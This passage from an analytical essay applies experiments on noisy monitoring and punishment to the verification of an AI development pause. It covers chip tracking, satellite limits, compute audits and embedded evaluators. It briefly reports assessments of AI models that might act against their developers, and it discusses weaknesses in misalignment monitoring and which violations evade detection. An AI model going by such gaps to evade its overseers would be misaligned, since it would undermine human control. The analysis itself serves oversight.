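A ban on fines is an extreme form of imposed leniency, and with poor signals it left people much better off, even though they contributed less. With accurate signals, people did better with fines once the fines had had time to work. In the last five rounds, groups with perfect signals achieved 69% of the possible gain with fines and 37% without. (The second figure comes from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.) When one signal in ten was wrong, groups with fines achieved 44%, which is not significantly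 better than having no fines. Grechenig and colleagues conclude that the law should require strong proof for sanctions, even if that sometimes means allowing none.

Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied false alarms alone, in a much longer game. Their 339 students in Sydney played 50 rounds in groups of three, and each round they contributed either all 20 of their points or nothing. In the noisy treatments, the public record showed 10% of contributions as "no contribution" but never showed a free rider as a contributor. Each point a student spent on fining another player took three points from that player in some groups and six in others.

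| Average per round | No fines | Fines of 3 for 1 | Fines of 6 for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, accurate records | 5.6 | 12.4 | 17.6 |
| Contribution, 10% false alarms | 4.0 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| Earnings, accurate records | 22.8 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Earnings, 10% false alarms | 22.0 | 19.1 | 23.5 |

Members earn 20 points each if nobody contributes and 30 if everybody does. With false alarms and ordinary fines, they averaged less than the 20 points they would have earned by doing nothing. They also earned less than groups without fines, a difference that is not statistically significant when group averages are compared but is significant in a regression on all the data. Heavy fines brought contributions close to the maximum, but the cost of the fines used up most of the benefit, so earnings were about the same as with no fines.

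False alarms also become a larger share of all alarms as cooperation improves, since only contributors can trigger them. The contribution rates imply that about 8% of the "no contribution" records were false under ordinary fines and 29% under heavy ones. Contributors fined because of a false record reacted less negatively than other fined contributors, but they still became less likely to contribute in the next round. In a pause that is working well, punishing false alarms would likewise discourage the parties that are complying.

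### What people bought

Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2021), in *Trigger-happy or precisionist?*, let people buy more accurate signals. (The figures here are from the 2019 working paper.) In Hamburg, 240 students played 20 rounds of nearly the same game as in Bonn, again in groups of four, starting with signals that were right half the time. At the start of each round, they could buy one step of accuracy to make their signals 75% accurate, or two to make them perfect. A step cost 0.2 points in half the groups and 1 point in the others, so perfect signals cost 0.4 or 2 points out of a round's income of 22. In half the groups at each price, everyone saw who had bought what before deciding how much to contribute.

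| Price of perfect information | 0.4, others see | 0.4, hidden | 2, others see | 2, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps bought (0 to 2) | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Average contribution (out of 20) | 15.3 | 14.7 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Points spent on fines, per member | 0.76 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 1.50 |
| Share of the possible gain realised, after all costs | 49% | 39% | 17% | 9% |

Almost everyone bought either two steps or none, so the averages imply that people bought perfect information a little over half the time at the lower price and about a quarter of the time at the higher one.

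People's lack of interest in the middle option is a clue to why they buy information. Nicklisch and colleagues worked out what members should buy if they only want to deter free riding as cheaply as possible. A free rider gains 0.6 points for each point withheld. With perfect signals, spending 0.2 points on fines per missing point cancels this gain, because each point spent takes three points from the person fined. With 50% accuracy, it takes 0.42 points, because free riders often escape fines and contributors are often fined by mistake. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, deterrence requires more retaliation when signals are less accurate.

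A member who enforces full contributions from one selfish partner wastes about 2.1 points a round on mistaken fines at 50% accuracy, 0.7 at 75% and nothing at 100%. Raising accuracy from 50% to 75% therefore saves about 1.4 points a round, and raising it from 75% to 100% saves about 0.7. If each step costs 1 point, such a member should buy the first and skip the second.

Hardly anyone did. A dislike of fining the wrong person would explain this better. Each step removes the same number of errors, so anyone who thinks the first is worth the price should think the second is too. Only choices at the higher price help to separate the two motives, because at the lower price both would lead people to buy perfect information. A preference for certainty would also fit the choices.

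This result is mildly discouraging for a pause, where no one can buy perfect evidence. People who turned down a cheap partial improvement might also turn it down if it were the only one available. But the experiment didn't test this, because anyone who wanted more accuracy could buy perfect information.

### What buyers did with the information

Members who had not bought information fined somebody in 14.3% of rounds, compared with 44.7% for those who had. People in Bonn, who had equally poor signals and no way to improve them, took 25% of their individual opportunities to fine. So people who could check but chose not to mostly didn't fine anyone. Some may never have intended to, which would also explain why they didn't buy information. Goeschl and Jarke, in *The Demand for Mutual Monitoring*, also varied the cost of checking before punishing and found that some people withheld punishment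 altogether.

Members who bought perfect information aimed their fines well. They spent about 0.19 points on fines for every point by which another member's contribution fell short of their own, almost exactly the 0.2 needed for deterrence. Members without that information spent about 0.01. Accurate information prevents mistaken punishment, but some people still punished maliciously, knowingly fining members who had contributed more than they had, especially when information was expensive.

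In Bonn, free access to more accurate information reduced punishment, while in Hamburg, people who bought more accurate information punished more. The results probably differ because people who pay to check are likely to be those who are prepared to act on the answer. Nicklisch and colleagues suggest that a high price may screen out less determined people or may itself create a commitment to punish. A government that has spent heavily on monitoring a rival could feel similar pressure to use what it finds, and would then be less lenient than its improved accuracy allows.

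### Did it pay?

Buying better information paid off for groups when it was cheap. Lowering the price raised the share of the possible gain that members realised by about 31 percentage points. Only two or three of these points came from the saving on the fee itself, and the rest came from higher contributions and less spending on fines. Groups that bought more information also earned more, and a group that always bought perfect information was estimated to realise 44 percentage points more of the gain than one that never did. This is weaker evidence than the effect of the price, which the researchers set, because groups that monitor a lot may be more cooperative to begin with.

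Buying information probably didn't pay off for the buyers. Members who bought more of it tended to rank lower in earnings within their group (correlation −0.27). They paid for the information and usually paid to fine others as well, while everyone shared the benefit of the contributions that followed. Nicklisch and colleagues call monitoring a third-order public good because members can free-ride on others' checking, as well as on their contributions and punishment. Those who had contributed more in the previous round also bought more information, so the most cooperative members tended to bear the cost.

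In a pause among five or six developers, each would prefer that another pay for the satellite images and make the accusation. This problem mostly disappears when there are only two parties, because neither can leave the checking to a third.

The Hamburg rules also made information more expensive than necessary, because members had to buy it before they saw any signal and so paid even in rounds when nothing looked wrong. A party to a pause could instead investigate only after an alarm. In the earlier example with 90% accuracy, alarms went off in 14% of periods, so checking only then would require about a seventh as many investigations as checking every period. This would expose false alarms but miss violations that set off no alarm.

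### Paying for a record that others can use

Two experiments tested whether people would pay to share what they know. In both, players changed partners at random within a group, so a partner's record mattered more than it would between two permanent rivals. The records were always accurate.

In Camera and Casari (2018), *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games*, 120 students played in groups of four. In each round, one member of a pair could give up 6 points so that the other gained 12. In one treatment, the potential giver could pay 1 point to see how the partner had behaved in the last six rounds. In another, the potential receiver could pay 1 point to put the giver's choice on a record that future partners could see for free.

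| | No records | Pay to see a record | Pay to add to a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the option | none | 12.1% | 24.5% |
| Cooperation | 48.2% | 49.4% | 37.5% |
| Gain per group and round, after costs (maximum 12) | 5.78 | 5.69 | 4.01 |

Neither option helped, and cooperation was significantly lower where people could pay to add to a record. Each treatment had only two sessions, so the evidence that this option did harm is weaker than the evidence that neither option helped. People did use the records they saw. For example, those who paid to look were about 40 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their partner had mostly cooperated. But people paid to look in only one case in eight, so having a good reputation rarely helped.

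People also spent their money on the wrong reports. They could have supported cooperation cheaply by reporting only defections, but they reported 33% of cooperative choices and only 16% of defections. Camera and Casari point out that even a reported defection was ambiguous, because the giver might have been retaliating for an earlier one. A record of suspected pause violations would have the same weakness unless it also showed what each party was responding to.

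Kamei and Nesterov (2024), in *Endogenous monitoring through voluntary reporting in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, tested whether the price was the obstacle. At the University of York, 360 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, with a 95% chance of another round. After each round, players could report what their partner had done. Reporting was free for some players and cost others 1 point, which was worth less than a penny and equal to a fifteenth of each player's gain from mutual cooperation. A report went either to the partner's next partner only or onto a permanent record for all later partners.

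| | Free, next partner | 1 point, next partner | Free, permanent | 1 point, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners reported | 71.7% | 20.7% | 77.5% | 28.4% |
| Past choices visible per partner (rough average) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 15.5 | 5.7 |

This tiny fee cut the number of reports by about two-thirds. Without any reporting, players cooperated in 35% of rounds. Free reporting raised this to 50% when only the next partner saw the report and to 58% when reports went on a permanent record. When players had to pay to report, cooperation improved significantly only with a permanent record, and they took several games to learn how to use it. The few reports they made accumulated on the record, where each could inform about 20 later decisions instead of one.

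Permanent storage may also explain why these players did better than Camera and Casari's, whose records went back only six rounds, though the games differed in other ways too. This suggests that a shared archive of inspection findings could be more useful in a pause with several parties than a larger number of reports that each party reads once and discards.

When reporting a partner to a permanent record cost a point, players who had cooperated again paid it more often than those who had defected. Cooperators reported 56% of partners who defected and 39% of those who cooperated, while defectors reported fewer than one partner in five. The defectors may not have seen the value of the records, or they may have been free-riding on other people's reports.

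Central monitoring is one way around this. *Peers or police?* (DeAngelo and Gee, 2020) found that monitoring by individual members and by an organised group led to similar contributions when the researchers imposed it, but the two no longer worked equally well when people had to choose monitoring themselves. The main problem may therefore be getting monitoring set up. Who would pay for it in an AI pause is a separate question.

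### Letting the other side know it is being watched

Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2017), in *Self-governance in noisy social dilemmas*, an earlier version of the Hamburg study, found that people did not, on average, buy more information when others could see them doing so. The researchers had predicted that they would, because the purchase would serve as a warning. Visible purchases did work as a warning, with members contributing about 1.4 points more for each extra step of accuracy that the others had bought on average. Groups also fined members less if they had paid to monitor.

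The same visibility may have lowered contributions when information was expensive. Few people bought it, everyone could see this, and contributions averaged 9.4 points, compared with 12.7 when purchases were hidden. The difference is only marginally significant, but it makes sense that people would contribute less when they can see that few others are checking.

*Should transparency be (in-)transparent?* (Drouvelis, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse, 2021) found a clearer benefit in a game where checking was free. In Birmingham, 176 participants played 15 rounds in fixed pairs. One player chose first whether to cooperate, and the second could look at that choice before responding. In some pairs, the first player learned at the end of the round whether the second had looked. Second players looked about 80% of the time either way, but the players cooperated 72% of the time when looking was visible and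 58% when it was hidden (p = 0.056). In a regression, the increase in mutual cooperation was 16 percentage points, which is statistically significant.

Drouvelis and colleagues found no sign that people resented being watched, a possibility they had considered. They argue that a second player who chooses to look at the first player's choice shows a willingness to return cooperation, which reassures the first player. Results from their control groups cast some doubt on this explanation. In those groups, a computer decided whether the second player saw the first player's choice, so looking revealed nothing about the second player's willingness to cooperate. Yet visibility raised cooperation by 19 points there, compared with 12 when players decided for themselves. It may simply help players to know whether a partner defected in response to their choice or without seeing it.

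Together with the Hamburg results, this favours monitoring a pause openly rather than secretly, as long as the monitoring is frequent. A party that can check only occasionally might do better to keep the timing of its checks secret.

### Paid accuracy and imposed leniency

None of these experiments compares groups that can pay for more accurate information with groups that must follow a lenient rule. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* comes close, since it includes noisy signals and lets some players commit to punishment rules in advance, but its treatments vary how people can punish, not how accurate the signals are. Goeschl, Haberl and Soldà (2023) vary only who carries out the monitoring and punishment.

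Hamburg and Bonn are roughly comparable because people in both started with the same 50% signals. Groups that could buy perfect information cheaply realised 39% to 49% of the possible gain, and groups in Bonn that could not fine anyone realised 44%. When perfect information was expensive, groups realised only 9% to 17%, about the same as groups in Bonn that fined on poor evidence. By this measure, banning fines did as well as offering cheap information and much better than offering expensive information.

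Accuracy would probably be more profitable over a longer period. Without fines, the Bonn groups realised 54% of the gain in the first five rounds but only 34% in the last five, because contributions kept falling. In Hamburg, where people could check and then fine, contributions stayed fairly stable for 20 rounds. The two studies also differed in other ways, including members' income and the length of the game, so a gap of a few points between them means little.

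The ban also left members a way to retaliate. They could not fine a free rider, but they could still stop contributing, and the steady fall in contributions suggests that many did. In a two-party pause, the main way to retaliate is to stop cooperating, so a lenient rule would have to restrain that. The Bonn result therefore supports keeping extra penalties out of an agreement when the evidence is poor, but it doesn't show that a party should keep pausing after repeated alarms.

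## How reliable is monitoring of an AI pause, and what follows if it stays poor?

In most of these experiments, players knew how often their signals were wrong. A government in a pause would have to guess, because nobody seems to have published an estimate of p for monitoring AI development. The verification reports of 2025 and 2026 give a few partial figures, mostly about finding chips and data centres. It is harder to tell what a rival is using its chips for, and hardest to detect research that needs only a few chips.

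### Finding the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so most proposals for monitoring a pause start with locating them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) draw on counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

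Ownership records don't show where a chip is. Using permits, company documents and satellite images, Epoch AI matched only 15% of the chips to particular sites, although it looked only for large sites. Sales records miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock. The top of the range is more than five times the bottom, which suggests that outsiders can count a rival's chips only roughly.

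Chips could also report their own location. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia has given no start date for its location checks, and the research centre CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That would usually identify a chip's country but not its building.

Rodriguez and Cox are more optimistic. They present Plan A, a proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China, and say that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that their owners could declare. This is compatible with Epoch AI's 15%, which covers only what outsiders have found. Even the remaining 1% would be about 200,000 chips.

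### What shows from outside

A satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size. This result is the closest thing to a published detection probability for an AI agreement, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it rests on a single analysis. It also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

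Several proposed agreements would require detecting much smaller sites. The table compares four of them, using Koopmanschap and Barten's list of thresholds. One is a treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to superhuman AI development. The other three are by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre, and Al Ramiah and colleagues. Two of the four set limits in operations per second, converted here to H100s at about 10¹⁵ operations per second each.

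| Proposal | Oversight of a cluster starts at | Clusters banned above | Training runs banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | no limit given | 10²⁴ operations |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no limit given | no limit given | 10²⁵ operations |
| Miotti and colleagues | about 100 H100s | about 10,000 H100s | 10²⁷ operations |
| Aguirre | about 1,000 H100s | about 100,000 H100s | 10²⁷ operations |

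The smallest sites that satellites can reliably find are 10 to 625 times as large as the clusters these agreements would oversee. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tightens the strictest threshold by also covering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Its plan for finding clusters that small relies on whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and an initial round-up of chips.

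Electricity records have a different weakness, which is that they don't show what the power is used for. A utility will notice a steady 10-megawatt load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, most of which presumably do no frontier training. Even a perfectly accurate power reading may provide almost no evidence about compliance, so p for power use alone could be close to 0.5.

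### Telling what the chips are doing

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a monitor would struggle to classify a data centre's work by power use alone if a state were trying to mislead it. Each data centre could instead keep a register of its chips' work, and inspectors could re-run a sample on computers that both sides trust. If the register accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a large forbidden run.

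In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use attached devices that record network traffic or physical measurements such as power. The three personnel-based layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In their summary, the researchers give no detection probability for any layer. They rate the effectiveness of all three personnel-based layers as unclear and expect that violators could get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially.

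Estimates of preparation time vary more than almost anything else in this literature. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* found no consensus on whether hardware checks could work between rival states.

| Method | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who visit sites, count chips and install cameras | almost none, if the host allows access | Scher and Thiergart |
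| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | relatively little | Baker and colleagues |
| One type of monitoring device for existing chips | under two years to design and test, before installation | Scher and Thiergart |
| Hardware checks between rival states | two years and tens of millions of dollars, or impossible | UN Scientific Advisory Board |
| Most other methods | years of research | Scher and Thiergart |

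Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in November 2024. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are still not ready to deploy. IFP, a think tank, recommends that the US government coordinate building a fully verifiable data centre, fund verification research and give intelligence agencies ways to monitor computing without a rival's help. Money is probably not the main obstacle, since Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost single-digit billions of dollars, with perhaps 0.1% to 1% added to the cost of each new data centre.

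The reliability of monitoring therefore depends on what the parties agree to stop. David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. An inspector can see that a building has no power, so p would be high for known sites, but the shutdown would also stop all their permitted work. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) compares two less drastic options. Monitors could check that chips only run approved models, which would support a full pause on training, or check that training stays within agreed limits, which is arguably harder. Anthropic's delay, which covers only pretraining, would be one of the harder cases.

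Companies could also publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose reports roughly every two weeks that separate work to make AI more capable from customer service, safety and other uses. In their example, capabilities research uses 66% of a company's computing power without pacing and 20% with it. They argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat.

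The 6% figure rests on argument, and nobody has yet measured it in a working audit. It also can't be used directly as the error rate p in the earlier formula, because large violations are easier to detect than small ones, so monitoring a pause will have no single p. If the figure means 6% of a company's total computing power, auditors would almost certainly notice a company that claimed 20% and used 66%, but might miss one that claimed 20% and used 25%. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, a 6% error would be 60,000 of them.

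### Why research is harder to see

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less computing power. According to RAND, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued through a two-year pause, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s at the start would need about 1,250 at the end, well below the size that satellites can reliably find. A pause that restricts only large training runs therefore becomes harder to monitor the longer it lasts, unless it also slows research.

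In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments might check compliance with a ban on such research. According to an analysis he cites, about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all computing clusters of that size. Eight H100s is half the lowest registration threshold in the table of proposals.

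Some features of AI research make it easier to monitor. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer eventually has to test them with more chips. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for governments to know who most of them are. But AI systems are taking over more of this work, and they are much easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. However, monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

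Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, including AI-assisted code reviews, advance registration of research plans and auditors who work full time inside high-risk organisations. Such auditors have a close precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The precedent for short-notice international inspections is weaker, because the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand them at any facility but no member ever has. The catalogue ranks the mechanisms informally by cost and benefit, and some are not ready to use. There is no figure for how reliably research can be monitored, not even a partial one like the figure for satellites.

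### A rival chooses where to cheat

In the experiments, a player could defect in only one way, and the signal was equally accurate every time. A rival in a pause could choose among several kinds of violation and would avoid those that monitors are likely to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals they compare are weakest at dealing with hidden computing capacity. Most of the proposals concentrate on known facilities, but monitors who can't find hidden ones see only the computing power that the parties choose to show them.

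The probability of detection is only part of the rival's calculation. Suppose the rival loses 12 points if caught and has the following options. The figures are illustrative.

| Violation | Gain if undetected or detected | Chance of detection | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large run at a declared site | 10 | 95% | −1.4 |
| Run at an undeclared site | 5 | 50% | −1.0 |
| Forbidden small-scale research | 2 | 10% | +0.8 |

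This rival would do the forbidden research. Raising detection at declared sites from 95% to 99% wouldn't change that. Raising the detection of research from 10% to 17% would make every kind of cheating unprofitable. Monitors would still have to watch the declared sites, because if detection there fell below about 77%, a large run would become the rival's best option.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn against putting all effort into the weakest channel, because progress there may be especially difficult. How much a rival could gain by cheating also matters. Failing to detect small-scale research is tolerable if the research brings the rival little, but serious if a few insights could be worth as much as a large training run.

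Using several channels to monitor for the same violation makes detection more likely. Two independent channels that each detect it half the time will together detect it 75% of the time. But false alarms also become more likely. If each of six independent channels raises a false alarm in 5% of the months when the rival complies, at least one will do so in about 26% of those months. A government that adds channels without deciding how to combine their evidence could therefore make the pause less stable.

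### Assessors inside the companies

People who work inside a company have the best chance of seeing what its research is for. *An update on independent evaluators*, published by Anthropic on 15 October 2026, describes how the company gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in mid-November, sets out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

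These arrangements built on a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated that the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Four competitors can evidently admit the same outside assessor. However, all four are American, and the pilot assessed whether AI agents might act against their developers, not whether the developers were keeping promises to each other.

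Outside reviewers can also get a company to correct its account. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, published an original and an updated review, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

A reassuring result is strong evidence only if the same methods would probably have detected a real danger. METR's review of a later Anthropic risk report, published on 20 October, covered Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

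METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival that relied on the published report would have had too much confidence in that monitoring. If the parties to a pause depend on embedded assessors, they need the assessors to say whether redactions have changed the conclusion, as METR did in its statement about the pilot.

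The assessors' methods may not keep up either. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, and MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work makes the same point about capability tests. A pause would give evaluators time to catch up. It would also simplify part of their task, because checking whether a company has started a forbidden training run is easier than judging how dangerous a model is.

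### When silence reassures too much

A party with poor monitoring will get few alarms even if its rival is cheating. Suppose A initially thinks there is a 30% chance that B is violating the pause, and A's monitors have a 5% chance each month of detecting a continuing violation. After a year without an alarm, A should still think there is about a 19% chance that B is cheating. If the monthly chance of detection were 30%, that figure would fall below 1%. Officials who don't know how likely their monitors are to detect a violation could easily treat a year without alarms as proof of compliance.

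Such overconfidence can do more damage than admitted ignorance. A party that knows its monitoring is poor can keep its own research ready to resume or limit the pause to activities it can check. A party that overestimates its monitoring may give up those precautions and be more lenient than the theoretical minimum accuracy allows.

### Arguments over what counts as enough

Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many on-site inspections a ban on all nuclear tests should include. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have resolved some false alarms, but they would also have created opportunities for espionage.

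Each government chose its number by deciding how much uncertainty it could accept, not by a technical calculation. If seismographs had left 50 ambiguous tremors a year, for instance, three inspections would have covered 6% of them and seven would have covered 14%. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the negotiations for a comprehensive ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which required the most intrusive verification.

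Like the 1963 test ban treaty, an AI agreement could leave out what governments can't agree on how to check. They could restrict large training runs but not research. Such an agreement might still be worth having, as the treaty was to those who wanted to end tests in the atmosphere, but research, the least visible route to better AI, would remain legal.

Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain why better instruments don't settle such arguments. Instruments have measurable error rates, but politicians decide which rates are acceptable. In the test-ban debate, real technical uncertainty let opponents treat any remaining chance of a hidden test as disqualifying, and let supporters stress how hard it would be to carry one out undetected. The parties to an AI pause would also have to decide how large a violation they must be able to detect,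 how quickly and with what probability.

Without agreed error rates, whenever there is a false alarm, the accused party can say that the method is unreliable, and the accuser can't show how often it is right. Joint testing could supply some of these rates. Before governments agreed on the comprehensive nuclear test-ban treaty, the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the treaty's verification system. Daley thinks an AI version would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises.

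### When the alarm comes too late

A correct signal may still arrive after the violation has achieved its purpose. Daley notes that monitors give no warning if they detect a training run only after someone has trained and copied the model. In the experiments, by contrast, a player who missed one defection could respond to the next, and the partner kept only the points from the missed round.

How quickly monitors need to detect a training run depends on the compute threshold. At full theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours, 10²⁵ in about 12 days, and 10²⁷ in more than three years. Real training runs are slower, perhaps by a factor of two or three, but a monthly report would still come too late to enforce a 10²⁴ limit, while leaving plenty of time to enforce one of 10²⁷. A rival with more chips would reach each threshold proportionally sooner.

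Pooling several months of weak signals could improve accuracy, but the delay is risky because the rival could complete a training run in the meantime and use the resulting model to help build the next one. Daley therefore recommends continuous checks during training, a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences that increase in steps.

### Access that reassures also exposes

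In Daley's summary, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because each state needs enough transparency to judge whether its adversary is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the inspected state that its adversary could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would reassure one side without endangering the other. Such a level is hardest to find when states can't learn enough from a distance and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on together.

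Vaynman and Tristan Volpe illustrate the difference with missiles and biotechnology. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and its owner may have valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. AI falls between the two. A large computing cluster is easy to spot, but it may serve customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the military at the same time. An inspector who checks how its chips are connected and used could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

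Daley argues that better technology may make this problem worse, even if it extracts more from less access. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, A needs access of at least 4 to feel reassured and B can safely allow up to 6, so any level between 4 and 6 would work. Better analysis lets A detect violations with less data, so its requirement falls to 3. But the same analysis lets A infer more of B's secrets from whatever data it receives. If B now considers anything above 2.5 unsafe, no level is acceptable to both.

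B also has to consider what A's future AI systems could learn from data A stores today. Daley describes a cycle in which a state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which requires more intrusive access and increases the fear of espionage again.

The argument shows that better analysis can narrow the room for agreement, but not that it usually will. In the example, the room narrows only if B's limit falls by more than A's requirement. Daley assumes an agreement to declare and monitor large training runs, and gives no case in which better analysis has already prevented an AI agreement. Some of the technology is meant to improve detection without revealing more. For example, location checks could disclose only a chip's general area, and states could re-run sensitive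 work in data centres they had jointly built and secured.

Daley says these methods need "filterability", meaning that monitors can separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected party can check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have demonstrated ways to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that this would work for frontier computing against a hostile state. Recent chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code without seeing each other's data, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that it is probably not secure against every state.

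A trusted auditor can reduce how much secret information two developers in the same country have to reveal, as the METR pilot suggests. Accurate monitoring between rival governments also requires them to reveal some secrets, and a government may refuse even when the equipment is cheap.

### How far imperfect detection can deter

Monitoring doesn't have to catch every violation to discourage them. A rival that would gain G by cheating has reason to comply if

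(q − f)L > G,

where q is the chance of an alarm if it cheats, f is the chance of a false alarm if it complies, and L is what an alarm costs it. When the two kinds of error are equally common, q − f is the familiar 2p − 1. With 20% detection and 2% false alarms, L has to be about 5.6 times the gain. If false alarms rise to 15%, it has to be 20 times the gain, even though detection is just as good.

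Nuclear safeguards also accept some risk of missing a violation. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the International Atomic Energy Agency's target at about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. No comparable target exists for monitoring an AI pause.

Even a low chance of detection also adds up if a violation takes time. A project with a 10% chance of discovery each month has a 72% chance of discovery within a year. Employees might also report the project. If 200 of them know about it and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it during the year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Loyal or frightened employees would lower this figure, and a government could select for loyalty, so Baker and colleagues are right to call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear. Rewards could make reporting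 more likely. Scher points to an American programme for reporting securities violations, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Scher expects a legal ban to deter much research that monitors would never see, because companies and individuals usually obey the law and investors avoid illegal work. He informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

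This kind of deterrence works best on companies, employees and investors, because a government can punish them. It protects much less against a government's own secret project, because the government can exempt its staff from the law. Only the threat of a response from other states deters such a project, and even a fairly high chance of eventual detection may not stop its leaders if they expect to gain a decisive lead first.

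## Do these results carry over to AI developers?

The largest difference between the laboratory and an AI pause is that, in a pause, a single missed violation may give a rival a lead that no later response can undo. The table lists this difference and several others.

| | In most experiments | In an AI pause | What the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | known and constant | unknown, and a rival can influence them | accuracy, and testing the monitors |
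| Stakes | small and equal | very large and often unequal | depends on whether the prize or the shared danger is larger |
| Parties | two | two states or several developers | accuracy |
| Rounds | 8 to 30 on average, all alike | perhaps few, and changing | accuracy |
| Decision-makers | individuals | organisations | unclear |
| Effect of one defection | over after the round | may build a lasting lead | accuracy and speed, unless leads are short-lived |

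### Unknown errors, more parties and organisations

A government that doesn't know how accurate its monitoring is can't tell how lenient it can safely be. With the payoffs from the Tokyo experiment, a rule suited to 90% accuracy would encourage cheating if the signals were only 70% accurate. In the closest experimental evidence, Evans and Sesmero's players at Purdue cooperated far less when they had to infer their partner's action from noisy payoffs. Testing the monitoring would therefore be worth paying for even if it didn't make the monitoring more accurate.

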